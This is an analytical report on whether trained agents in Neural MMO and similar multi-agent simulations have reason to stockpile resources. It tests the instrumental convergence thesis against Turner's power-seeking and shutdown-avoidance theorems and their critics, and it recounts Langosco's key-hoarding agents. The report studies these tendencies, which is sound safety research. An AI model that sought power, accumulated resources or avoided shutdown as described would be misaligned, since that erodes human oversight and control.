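# Do resources have lasting value to agents in Neural MMO, the AI Economist and Melting Pot?

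## How a resource can be worth having to a trained agent

Neural MMO, the AI Economist and Melting Pot are simulated worlds in which researchers train artificial agents together. Neural MMO, which OpenAI released in 2019, puts many agents on a map in the style of an online role-playing game, where they forage, fight and, in later versions, trade. The AI Economist, from Salesforce, is a small grid-world economy where agents gather wood and stone, build houses for coin and pay tax on their income. Melting Pot, from DeepMind, is a collection of short multiplayer games, many of which pose a social problem, such as how to share an orchard that the players can strip bare. All three worlds have plenty of things to collect, but none was designed to test whether an agent will keep them for later.

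This matters to people who work on AI safety because many of them expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire resources whatever its final goal, since money, energy or computing power would help with almost any goal. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of it says roughly that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026) takes this statement as his target in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

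One way to test such a claim is to build a "model organism" of misalignment. In AI safety, this means a system that shows a feared behaviour, takes little compute to train and is simple enough to analyse in detail. A model organism of accumulation has to stockpile resources without being directly rewarded for it. If the designer rewards an agent for every coin it holds, a hoard of coins shows little more than that the training worked. The interesting case is an agent that gets no reward for coins but stockpiles them because they help it get what it is rewarded for.

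Agents have learned to control objects without being directly rewarded for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which agents scored points only for hiding or for finding each other. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. But a hider presumably has no use for another block once its doorway is shut, so the experiment shows agents using resources but leaves open whether they would accumulate them.

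### Reward, policy and value

The agents in these worlds learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. At each step, an agent observes the world and picks an action, then the simulation updates the world and returns a reward. The designer sets the reward, which might be one point per apple or one point per step survived. The agent's policy, in practice a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the simulation from start to reset, and the reset normally wipes out whatever the agent has gathered.

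Since rewards arrive at different times, training needs an exchange rate between now and later. This is the discount factor, usually written γ, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The quantity that training tries to raise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step on, and so forth. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value and a reward five hundred steps away for less than 1 per cent. At 0.9 the reward a hundred steps away has all but vanished. A designer who sets γ low has more or less ruled out saving before the agent takes its first step.

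The value of a state, V, is the discounted sum of reward that an agent can expect from that state onward. Optimal value assumes the agent follows the best possible policy from then on, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. On-policy value assumes the agent follows the policy it actually has. An agent with plenty of money may be in a state with high optimal value but low on-policy value because it never learned to buy things. Neither value implies that the agent wants anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that training a system with reward does not establish that it explicitly maximises that reward in use.

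All three platforms use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once, each from its own reward or a shared one. To any one agent, the others are part of the world, and their behaviour changes as they learn. A pile of wood can therefore gain or lose value even if the wood and the rules stay the same, because other agents have learned to buy it or steal it.

### What one more unit is worth

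A resource can matter to a trained agent in two ways. Its reward value is the reward the agent receives directly for gaining, holding or consuming it. Its instrumental value is the expected future reward it adds by enabling later actions. In ordinary life, chocolate has mostly reward value and money has mostly instrumental value.

Totals are a poor guide here, because accumulation is a matter of going on gathering after one already has some. The useful number is the value of one more unit. Take two states that are alike in every respect except that the agent holds k units in one and k + 1 in the other, and compute

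V(state with k + 1 units) − V(state with k units),

after striking out of the reward function any payment for the stock itself. What remains is instrumental value at the margin.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple, which then disappears. The apple has a reward value of 1 and no instrumental value. Suppose also that picking up an axe gives no reward, but lets the agent pick one apple per step for each of the five steps left in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the first apple arriving one step later, the axe has an instrumental value of 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵, or about 4.85, and no reward value. An agent that must choose between an apple now and the axe does much better with the axe.

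A second axe is worth nothing because the agent can swing only one at a time. Its best prospects are 4.85 with either one axe or two. A single axe therefore has instrumental value, but a surplus, meaning any amount beyond what the agent's current needs or plans require, does not. Accumulation means building up a surplus over time instead of consuming, spending or leaving the resource. Dividing the total of 4.85 between the two axes would wrongly suggest that each is worth about 2.43 and that the world gives agents a reason to collect them.

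Small changes to the rules affect these numbers a lot. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.99, the first axe is worth 0.97, slightly less than one apple, so the best policy is to take the apple. If axes wear out after five steps and the episode has ten steps left, the agent can use a second axe after the first wears out. The second axe is then worth about 4.61, and a third is worth nothing. If the designer gives a reward of 0.2 per step for every axe held, the second axe raises V by 0.97, but all of that increase is reward value, and without that reward the difference is zero again.

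Uncertainty can also give the spare some value. If the first axe has a one in ten chance of breaking before it brings down any apples, and the spare is sound, then the spare is worth a tenth of 4.85, or about 0.49. This is option value, the part of instrumental value that exists because the agent does not yet know what it will need. If the agent could observe in advance that the first axe would hold, it would have no reason to pick up the spare. Much of what people call prudent saving has this kind of value, which does not exist in a world where needs are fully predictable.

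### Four questions to ask of a resource

The example suggests what to look for in any simulated world, well before training anything in it.

1. Does the resource pay reward itself? If it does, an agent that gathers it may simply be doing the job the designer set. Designers often add such payments for convenience, a practice called reward shaping, in which intermediate behaviour such as gathering earns extra reward to speed up learning. A shaped reward does not abolish instrumental value, but an observer can no longer read that value off the agent's behaviour.
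2. Can the agent convert it into later reward? There has to be some route from holding the thing to earning, whether by crafting, trading, surviving longer or shutting out a rival. Without a route, the only explanations left for gathering are direct payment and habit.
3. Is more of it still useful? This is where the axe fails. Carrying limits, one-at-a-time tools and needs that fill up all push the value of the next unit toward zero, while a market in which the agent can sell its spare units may hold that value up.
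4. Does it last? Food may rot, a thief may take the coin, and the reset takes everything. A stock has to survive until the moment of use, and that moment has to fall close enough for the discount factor to leave something of the reward.

A world is suited to studying accumulation if the answer to the first question is no and the answers to the other three are yes. A yes to the first question is a smaller defect than a no to any of the others, because a designer can remove a reward more easily than invent a use for a resource.

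The fact that an agent gathers a resource is only weak evidence that the resource is worth having. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake. When put into a world with plentiful keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A key that opens nothing adds nothing to future reward, so those keys were worthless by the marginal measure. Nor does a lack of gathering show that a resource is worthless, since a stock may have great optimal value in a world where no agent ever learns to build one.

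### The theorems on power-seeking and their critics

The expectation that agents will accumulate has a mathematical argument behind it as well as an intuitive one. The central work is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose conference version appeared in 2021. They consider a Markov decision process, which is a world with finitely many states, finitely many actions and fixed odds of moving from one state to the next. Rewards attach to states. They then ask how good a state is when one does not know which rewards the agent will face, and define its power as

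POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is optimal value, R(s) is the reward for being in the current state (which the agent can no longer influence), and E is an average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward of every state is a random draw between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

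The theorem about behaviour rests on a swapping argument. If a reward function makes the dead end the best place to go, swapping the dead end's reward with that of one of the two open states makes the open side best. Each reward function that favours the dead end therefore has a partner that favours the open side, so the dead end can never be best under a majority of a reward function's rearrangements. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps options open and, when the objective is long-run average reward, avoids shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened "at least half" of the rearrangements to "at least three-quarters" for avoiding shutdown in a toy world of this kind.

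The proof does not deal with resources such as wood or coin. At the end of the earlier paper, Turner and colleagues explicitly conjecture that with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal, and that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking by one agent disempowers others. Thorstad rightly complains that they make the step to resources "without extended argument".

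The step is partly sound. Sienicki and Sienicki show that if an agent gains options while every old option keeps its value and becomes no harder to use, the best attainable value cannot fall, though it may not rise. With the second axe, it stays the same. The requirement that old options become no harder to use is also difficult to meet, because gathering takes time, may change the environment and may provoke other agents. Any of these can give the next unit a negative value.

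*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using decision trees instead of rewards at each step. In these trees, an agent's choices and chance events lead to an outcome. One position gives more power than another if it makes a wider set of probability distributions over outcomes available. When the wider set only contains the narrower one, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it, but not certain to. When the wider set extends past the narrower one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might belong in this second class, but calls the link to resources "a bit more tenuous" because few resources improve an agent's ability to achieve every possible end. An axe, for example, helps with only some ends.

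He also proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict which one an agent will choose when its goals are unknown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is content with every outcome except one does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Similarly, whether a stock of food or a stock of building stone is worth more to an agent depends on what the environment rewards.

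This is relevant to what I think is Thorstad's best objection, that we learn little about an agent from facts about most rearrangements of its rewards, because the agent has only its actual rewards.

An agent can throw an axe away but cannot create one from nothing, so a state with two axes allows more possible futures than a state with one, and it will tend to score as more powerful when averaged over arbitrary rewards. But the second axe is worth nothing under the reward this world actually uses. Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers do not choose reward functions blindly.

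Thorstad takes this further with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. Anyone who finds that absurd because all the sheep-counting amounts to one state has stopped treating the number of states as a guide to behaviour. Counting inventory states can mislead in the same way. If a game records a hundred colours of useless pebble, it has a vast number of distinct states, but the agent has no more reason to collect pebbles.

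This dispute is hard to settle for unknown future systems because nobody can write down their goals. In a simulated world, the reward function is in the code, so a researcher can compute or estimate the value of one more unit of a resource without counting how many hypothetical reward functions would favor it.

Other critics accept that there is a tendency but question how strong it is. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis, and allows that agents with random desires may lean toward preserving options. Thorstad reads him as saying that this lean does not amount to a drive to make options as secure as possible. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, accepts this criticism's point that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". *Questioning Instrumental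 Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for the tendency in a language model at successive points in its training, treats convergence as a conditional thesis. It argues that the safety concern survives the critiques, but that they change what experiments have to show.

One recent experiment connects having options with gathering resources. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), the training objective was empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent collected many different materials and used them to craft tools and build houses. The illustrated behaviour comes from a single training seed. More importantly, the objective rewarded control directly, so the experiment supports the claim that seeking control leads to gathering resources, but it does not test whether an agent with an ordinary task would come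 to value control.

Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive where an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. Neural MMO, the AI Economist and Melting Pot are all crowded worlds. An agent there gathers resources among rivals that can undercut it, rob it or finish the berries first, so the value of its next unit depends on what those rivals have learned to do.

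## Food, water and armour in Neural MMO

The world of Neural MMO is a grid of tiles, and each step of the simulation is called a tick. On each tick, an agent can move one tile and attack one other agent within reach. Forest tiles hold food, and an agent beside a water tile can drink. Grass is empty, stone blocks movement, and lava kills on contact. In the first version, agents could gain only food and water. Later versions added skill and armour, then gold, professions and a market.

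### How an agent stays alive

In the first paper on the platform, *Neural MMO* (2019), an agent starts with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health. The agent loses 1 food and 1 water every tick. Stepping onto a forest tile adds 5 food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back on each tick. Standing next to water, which never runs out, refills part of the agent's water stock. Once either stock reaches zero, the agent starts to lose health, and it dies when it has none left.

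The five food from a forest tile lasts an agent five ticks, and a stripped tile takes 40 ticks on average to recover, so one agent needs at least eight forest tiles to live on. The 128 agents that shared a world in the 2019 experiments would need at least 1,024. An agent with a patch of forest to itself would have little trouble finding food, so its main problem is competition from the other 127 agents.

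Later versions kept the cycle and changed the numbers. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), agents start with 10 food, 10 water and 10 health, and regain health while food and water are both above half. This version also added skills. Foraging for food raises an agent's Hunting level, and foraging for water raises its Fishing level. A higher level lets the agent take more from each tile and carry more. Fighting raises separate skills, which bring more accurate and damaging attacks, better defence and higher maximum health.

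According to Neural MMO's *Game Wiki*, which covers version 2.0, agents start with 100 health, food and water, and lose 5 food and 5 water per tick. An agent that finds neither runs out of both after 20 ticks, then loses 20 health per tick and dies by about tick 25. One tile of foliage, the new name for forest, now refills food to 100. Eating early therefore wastes most of the tile, since an agent with 95 food gains only 5 from it, while an agent with 10 gains 90. Agents still benefit from not running low, because they recover 10 health per tick while both food and water are above half.

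### Two rewards that nearly agree

In 2019 each agent received a reward of 1 for every tick it was alive, with a discount factor of 0.99. The 2020 version changed the reward to −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) kept the −1 reward for dying as the default.

The switch matters less than it seems to. Suppose an agent will die T ticks from now. The first reward gives it a discounted total of

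1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

and the second gives it −γᵀ. Multiply the first total by (1 − γ), subtract 1, and the result is the second. With the same discount factor, then, the two rewards rank all futures that end in death in the same order. They come apart for an agent that is still alive when the simulation resets, because that agent escapes the penalty altogether.

The discount factor makes a bigger difference. At 0.95, delaying death from tick 10 to tick 30 raises the total discounted reward from −0.60 to −0.21, which gives an agent a strong reason to pick up food. Avoiding death at tick 100 altogether raises it only from −0.006 to 0. A store of food that would save an agent's life a hundred ticks later was therefore worth almost nothing in the 2020 set-up, but could still be worth a good deal with the 2019 discount factor of 0.99.

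Neither reward directly includes food, water, skill or armour. The 2021 platform also offers an optional "achievement" reward that agents receive once for each milestone, such as getting a first piece of armour, so readers of any later Neural MMO result need to check which reward the agents had.

### A world without resets

The first Neural MMO ran without resets, unlike most reinforcement learning simulations, which restart every few hundred or thousand steps. OpenAI's announcement, *Neural MMO*, lists "no environment resets" among the platform's main features, and in 2020 Suarez and colleagues still described the world as never reset during training. While some agents starved or died in fights, new ones entered at a rate of one per tick, up to a cap of 128, and found the forest as earlier foragers had left it.

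The map and the population persisted, but an agent's own stock was lost when it died, and new agents inherited nothing. Because the world did not reset, an agent did have a chance of a very long life in which a stock could prove useful. A conference poster from Neural MMO (2020) mentions agents that survived for more than 10,000 ticks.

Resetting the world only once limits how many worlds a computer can run in parallel, so the developers later recommended more frequent resets in the Neural MMO documentation, after about 1,000 steps on small maps and 5,000 or more on large ones. The 2021 experiments reset after 1,024 steps on small maps and 8,192 on large ones. Average lifetimes on the small maps ranged from about 30 to 250 ticks, so most agents there died and lost their stocks long before a reset.

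An agent may not keep its food and water for long, because other agents can take them. In the 2019 rules, damage moves food and water from the victim to the attacker, and the 2020 and 2021 papers also describe agents taking resources from those they attack. Each agent can see the food, water and health of others in view, so a full stock might attract thieves. An extra unit of food could then have negative value. None of the papers reports whether attackers targeted agents with more food and water.

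### What crowding did to foraging

The 2019 experiments varied the number of agents in the world. Agents explored more widely when there were more of them, because an agent with few rivals can live off the forest near its starting point, but one with many has to find forest that nobody has stripped. OpenAI also merged agents from different experiments into one world, where those trained in larger populations consistently did better.

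A second set of runs varied the number of populations, meaning groups of agents that share one set of network weights. With more populations, the groups spread out and settled in different parts of the map. Suarez and colleagues say this happens because an agent cannot out-compete others with the same policy, so each population drifts toward an area with enough food for all its members. They compare this to niches in nature, although these populations differ only in where they forage.

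OpenAI's researchers also placed a second agent at each position around a first one and recorded the first agent's estimate of its future reward. The resulting maps looked like a bull's eye, and the agent learned to avoid close neighbours after only a few minutes of training. These estimates could also show what a trained agent expects from one more unit of food, but the researchers used them only for the position of rivals.

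In 2021, Suarez and colleagues studied crowding again, this time with fighting turned off and skills turned on. They trained agents for one day in worlds capped at 4, 32 or 256 agents. Agents from the smallest population learned unstably and foraged only around their starting point, while those from the largest covered the whole map. As the cap rose, the average distance from the starting point increased from 7.7 to 11.4 to 15.4 tiles, and the average lifetime from 89 to 144 to 227 ticks. Suarez and colleagues attribute the short lives of the first group to overcrowding and starvation in a test world that held more agents than they had trained with.

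Agents responded to competition for scarce food by walking farther to find it, but this is not evidence that they stockpiled resources. The average foraging level rose with the population cap, from 17.4 to 21.6, but agents gain foraging levels by eating and drinking, and agents that live two and a half times as long do more of both.

### From foraging to armour

The most interesting 2021 experiment for studying acquisition had every game system switched on, including computer-run characters that follow fixed scripts. Passive characters are weak and run away, neutral ones fight back, and hostile ones hunt. Each character's armour depends on its level, and an agent that defeats one gets equipment and combat experience. Armour gives a large defensive bonus against both characters and other agents.

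Up to 256 agents shared maps of 128 by 128 tiles, and the only reward was −1 for dying. The agents first learned to forage and explore. Then they learned to fight each other, and average lifetime and exploration fell because every agent was now surrounded by capable fighters. Finally they learned to pick out the passive characters, which drop equipment and do not fight back. Suarez and colleagues attribute this progression to competition, since each skill that agents learn makes the world harder for the others and gives them a reason to learn the next.

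On larger maps, with up to 1,024 agents, the progression looked similar, but learning was less stable and further training made the agents worse. The paper compares the trained agents with two hand-written scripts, one that forages and one that also attacks agents it estimates to be weaker. In the table, "fighter" means an agent that can attack, and "armour" means the average level of the armour agents obtained from computer-run characters.

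| Agent and map | Lifetime (ticks) | Agents killed | Armour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forager, small | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Scripted forager, small | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained fighter, small | 52 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Scripted fighter, small | 77 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Trained forager, large | 356 | 0 | 0 |
| Scripted forager, large | 3,224 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained fighter, large | 57 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Scripted fighter, large | 426 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

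Each row comes from a world full of copies of the same agent. The foragers in the first row therefore faced no fighters, so the trained fighter's 52 ticks do not show that fighting or armour is bad for an agent. The comparison between the two foragers is fairer. The trained forager lasted about half as long as a simple scripted one on small maps and about a ninth as long on large ones. Suarez and colleagues add that the scripts are far from optimal. Resources that these agents failed to gather might therefore still have been well worth gathering.

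The large-map fighter probably scored zero for armour because it met few characters worth attacking. It died within about 57 ticks, only a few tiles from its starting point. On a small map, without further training, the same fighter reached an armour level of 0.25, nearly the same as the agent trained there.

### The four questions

Under the survival reward, the answers for the four resources are these.

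| Resource | Pays reward itself? | Converts into later reward? | Is more still useful? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | No | Yes, it prevents starvation | Up to the maximum | Falls every tick, and attackers can take it |
| Water | No | Yes, it prevents death by thirst | Up to the maximum, and less near a pool | Falls every tick, and attackers can take it |
| Skill | No | Yes, through bigger harvests and stronger fighting | Yes, as levels rise | For the agent's life |
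| Armour | No | Yes, through defence | Better armour is, a spare is not | For the agent's life |

On paper this is a promising set of answers, above all because the first column is all "no". The weak column is the third.

Under the 2020 rules, a beginner starts with 10 units of food and uses 1 per tick. If the next forest is three ticks away and certain to be full, the agent needs only three units to reach it, and the other seven add almost nothing. They become useful if a rival may strip the forest first, because the agent would then have to walk to another. The spare food therefore has option value, which is considerable on a crowded map. But an agent with ten units can't save up twenty in response to greater danger, because its stock is capped. Under the 2.0 rules, a full stock lasts 20 ticks, and an agent can extend that only by carrying food in another form.

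The agent also has little to decide. In 2021 it could only move and attack. Its food stock rises when it steps on a food tile and falls at a fixed rate, so the agent cannot save food by eating less or put some aside.

Skill partly overcomes this limit, because a higher Hunting level raises the maximum food an agent can carry. Suppose a stretch of grass takes 12 ticks to cross. A beginner with 10 food loses health for the last part of the walk, while an agent carrying 12 gets across unharmed. Skill is also the most durable thing an agent has, because it doesn't drain and can't be stolen. But agents forage because they are hungry and gain skill automatically, so a rising level does not show that they sought the skill. According to the 2020 poster, agents learn to reach higher levels over the course of training, but agents that had simply learned to stay alive would do that too. Separating the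 two motives would require a choice between food now and experience now, which the early game seldom offers.

Armour, by contrast, does take a detour to obtain. Under the 2.0 rules, an agent can wear three pieces (a hat, a top and a bottom), none above the level of its highest skill. A second hat gives it no extra protection. Agents had no way to trade a spare hat in 2021, but it could have value for sale in later versions, which have a market.

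### Did the agents want the armour?

The 2021 result is fairly good evidence of instrumental acquisition. The reward does not directly include armour, but armour helps an agent survive, and trained agents came to prefer the characters that drop it at the least risk. The armour measure also rose throughout training, even while lifetimes fell.

This reading has a gap, though, because defeating a passive character is safe and brings combat experience as well as equipment. Suarez and colleagues list all three attractions together. Agents might have attacked these characters just as eagerly for the experience if they had dropped nothing, and the paper reports no run that tests this. An agent trained to attack other agents may also simply do better against targets that run away. Some of the armour would then be a by-product of fighting, as skill is a by-product of foraging.

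The amounts were also small. If the lowest armour counts as level 1, an average of 0.27 means that at most about a quarter of the agents had any. The paper reports only averages, so it is unclear whether many agents had one low-level piece each or a few were well equipped.

Agents trained on 16,384 different maps defeated computer-run characters for equipment three times as often as agents trained on 32 maps. On unfamiliar maps, however, they lived for 53 ticks on average, against 62 for the agents trained on 32 maps. Average lifetime cannot settle whether armour was useful to its owner, because the agents with more armour also faced opponents with more armour. One agent's armour can be worth having even when everyone would live longer if nobody fought.

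All the agents also shared one set of network weights, trained on their pooled experience. The sequence from foraging to fighting to armour is therefore the learning history of one policy, not 256 separate discoveries that armour is worth having. Sharing weights is a sensible way to save computing power, but it leaves open whether agents that learned separately would all develop the same habit, or whether some would specialise in robbing those that did.

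Most importantly, nobody tested whether agents sought more armour than they could use. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can learn to obtain a useful item without being rewarded for getting it, much as the hide-and-seek agents learned to use blocks. It provides no evidence of accumulation, and could hardly have done so, because extra armour is of no use to an agent that has one good set.

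### Teams that could not starve

The early rules are easy to change. In one 2021 experiment, Suarez and colleagues put agents in teams of four with a shared reward. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers forbade attacks between teammates and added a reward for attacking others. The teams then split into pairs to fight other pairs.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) changed Neural MMO more thoroughly in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. They used it as one of four test worlds to study why small teams often learn better than large ones. Teammates shared their food and water and split their rewards equally. The researchers removed death by starvation so that every episode would last 1,000 steps. They also placed the forests and lakes apart and started the agents between them. The food and water stocks each ran from 0 to 1, fell by 0.02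 per step and rose by 0.1 with each harvest.

Because agents could no longer starve, Radke and colleagues gave food and water a new purpose through the reward. An agent was rewarded for any increase in whichever of the two stocks was lower, with no penalty when that stock fell. If food stands at 0.8 and water at 0.3, harvesting more food brings no reward, while harvesting water brings about 0.08 after the step's decline is subtracted. The reward now depends directly on the stocks, which changes the answer to the first question from no to yes. Food gathered while water is lower has a delayed use, since it lets later water count, but that later reward is still for stock. Without the reward for stock, no reward remains, so neither resource has instrumental value in this version.

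Agents on their own earned no reward and stayed in the empty middle of the map. Teams of two, three or four did best. In pairs, one agent gathered food and the other water, and teams of four put two agents on each. With five or nine agents, teammates began to interfere with each other. Small teams also did best in the other test worlds. The paper gives the number of training runs as eight in the main text and five in the appendix.

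The lone agent's failure is probably the most useful result here on stockpiling. One harvest lasts five steps, so an agent that has let both stocks run down must gather food several times, carry it to a lake and drink before the food runs out. It gets no reward until it has done all of that. The rules allow this, since a full stock lasts 50 steps, but the agent never learned to do it in training. Sharing made the world easier to learn because one agent could stay by the trees and the other by the water, which removed the only journey that required saving food.

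## Gold, equipment and trade in the Neural MMO competitions

In 2022, version 1.6 of Neural MMO gave agents much better ways to save. They could carry spare goods, sell what they could not use and keep the proceeds as gold. A competition on this version drew more than 1,600 submissions, which provide some evidence of what capable agents did with their gold.

### Eight professions that need each other

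*Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* (Suarez and Isola, 2022) describes a new economy designed so that no agent can produce everything it needs. The economy has three combat professions and five gathering professions.

| Profession | Provides | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Melee, range and mage | Armour, weapons, tools and gold from defeated characters | A sword, bow or wand, with matching ammunition |
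| Fishing | Rations, which restore food and water | Rod |
| Herbalism | Poultices, which restore health | Gloves |
| Prospecting | Scrap, the ammunition for swords | Pickaxe |
| Carving | Shavings, the ammunition for bows | Chisel |
| Alchemy | Shards, the ammunition for wands | Arcane focus |

Fighters use up ammunition as they attack, so they have to keep buying it from gatherers or stop fighting to collect it themselves. Gatherers can buy better tools from fighters, who take them from the computer-run characters they defeat.

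All items except gold come in ten levels. An agent needs level 6 in the range profession to use a level 6 bow, but level 6 in any profession is enough for level 6 armour. Agents gain levels through practice, and each level takes more experience than the last, so an agent that divides its time among all eight professions ends up with poor equipment.

Suarez and Isola tested this design with hand-written scripts. They ran ten simulations with specialists and ten with generalists, which also spent time on other skills. The best specialists gained experience faster than the best generalists and acquired better tools and equipment. The scripts made agents sell whatever they did not need, so the trading in these runs is not evidence that agents learn to trade.

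Agents trade on a single market that covers the whole map. According to Neural MMO's *NMMO Gameplay Narrative*, a guide to version 2.0, a seller sets a price in gold, the item immediately leaves the seller's inventory, and any other agent can buy it. Buyers see only the best current offer for each item at each level. Agents get gold by selling items or by defeating computer-run characters, each carrying gold equal to its level. An agent can carry only 12 items, including armour, weapons, tools and consumables.

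Rations let agents store food in a way that earlier versions did not. Under the 2.0 rules, a ration restores 5 food and 5 water per level, and an agent uses 5 of each per tick. If each ration takes one slot, an agent can carry 12. Twelve level 1 rations keep it going for 12 extra ticks, and twelve level 10 rations last 120 ticks, six times as long as a full stock of food and water. But an agent that fills its inventory with rations has no room for a sword.

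### From scrap to a wand

A resource can now go through several steps before it helps an agent survive. For example, a level 4 mage might walk over ore and pick up scrap, which is ammunition for swords. The mage fights with a wand, so it can't use the scrap, but it can sell it to a swordsman. Once the mage has 5 gold, it can buy a level 4 wand. The wand increases its damage, which might let it survive a fight it would otherwise have lost.

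Suarez and Isola published an event log from one simulation in which an agent offered a level 4 wand for 5 gold and the buyer equipped it. Shortly afterwards, a mage attack did 142 damage, compared with 25 for a mage attack near the start of the simulation. An agent with 100 health could survive three hits of 25 but not one of 142.

The wand was only partly responsible, because the attacker had also risen from level 1 to level 4. The log also omits the agents' names and records only the first time each kind of event happens, so the buyer and the attacker may not be the same agent. These agents followed scripts, so the log shows that the rules allow the chain, but not whether an agent can learn it.

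Agents can also spend gold on protection. In the 2.0 rules, the damage from an attack is

multiplier × offence × 15/(15 + defence),

where the multiplier depends on which fighting styles meet. The number of hits an agent can take is therefore proportional to 15 + defence. Every 15 points of defence adds as many hits as the agent could have taken with no defence at all. Holding any tool gives 30 points, which triples the number of hits, though an agent holding a tool can't hold a weapon. The benefit of each extra point does not shrink, but the limit of three pieces of armour still applies.

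### A contest that ignored gold

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which each game had 128 agents, in 16 teams of eight, on a map of 128 by 128 tiles. From tick 240, a safe zone shrank by one tile every 16 ticks, and agents outside it took damage in proportion to their distance from it. If the zone closed in from every side, it would be about 33 tiles across by tick 1,000 and cover about 7 per cent of the map.

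Gold did not count towards a team's score or break ties. A team earned 0.5 points for each opposing agent it finished off, plus points for how long its last member survived: 10 for the longest-lived team, then 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the next seven, and none for the rest. If teams tied on survival time, the one with more survivors ranked higher, followed by the one whose agents had the higher average level.

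Gold is therefore the clearest candidate in Neural MMO for a purely instrumental resource. Food and armour didn't count towards the score either, but an agent can use only a limited amount of them, while gold can buy whatever the agent lacks. Suarez and Isola call gold "inherently valuable" because it is the only currency, but in this report's terms its value is instrumental, since an agent can't eat it, wear it or fight with it.

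The value of one more coin depends on what is for sale. Suppose an agent has 4 gold, the wand it needs costs 5, and the wand would raise its team's chance of finishing first instead of second from 40 to 60 per cent. First place is worth 4 points more than second, so the fifth coin is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. A sixth coin is worth nothing if the agent is sure to get the wand and needs nothing else. If there is a one in four chance that another agent buys the wand first, and the next one costs 6, the sixth coin has an option value of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 points. Agents can't predict what others will put up for sale, so spare gold should often have some option value.

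Gold becomes less useful once an agent owns the best equipment it can use. In Suarez and Isola's log, every price is one more than the item's level, so a level 5 weapon and three pieces of level 5 armour would cost 24 gold. A level 5 agent with all four can't use anything better until its skill rises. It can still buy rations and ammunition, and it may want a reserve in case prices rise, but several hundred gold would be hard to justify in a game of about a thousand ticks.

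The shrinking safe zone gives agents a reason to prepare early, since food becomes scarcer and enemies harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues say that most entrants played cautiously to earn the 10 points for survival, which may have put them at a disadvantage once fighting became inevitable. The overall winner, realikun, went after more opponents and won every track. Defeating eight more opponents earned as many points as finishing first instead of second for survival, so a good weapon could raise a team's score even if it didn't help the team survive longer.

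### What the policies bought and sold

Agents tended to keep weapons and restorative potions. They sold some of their other supplies, which Liu and colleagues attribute to limited inventory space. Agents asked more for higher-level weapons and tools, but sometimes cut the price of top-level items that were too expensive to sell. This "human-like" trading surprised the organisers.

Neither weapons nor potions scored points, so agents probably kept them because they were useful later. The sales are harder to interpret because the competition's list of actions includes using and selling an item but not discarding it. An agent that needed an empty inventory slot might have to sell something even if the gold had no value to it. It could accumulate gold this way without ever learning to spend it.

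The price cuts might help distinguish between these explanations. Under the 2.0 rules, listing an item immediately removes it from the seller's inventory, so an agent that listed items only to free space could ask any price. If the 2022 version worked the same way, the price cuts suggest that agents were selling for gold. If items stayed in the inventory until someone bought them, a lower price could also free the slot sooner.

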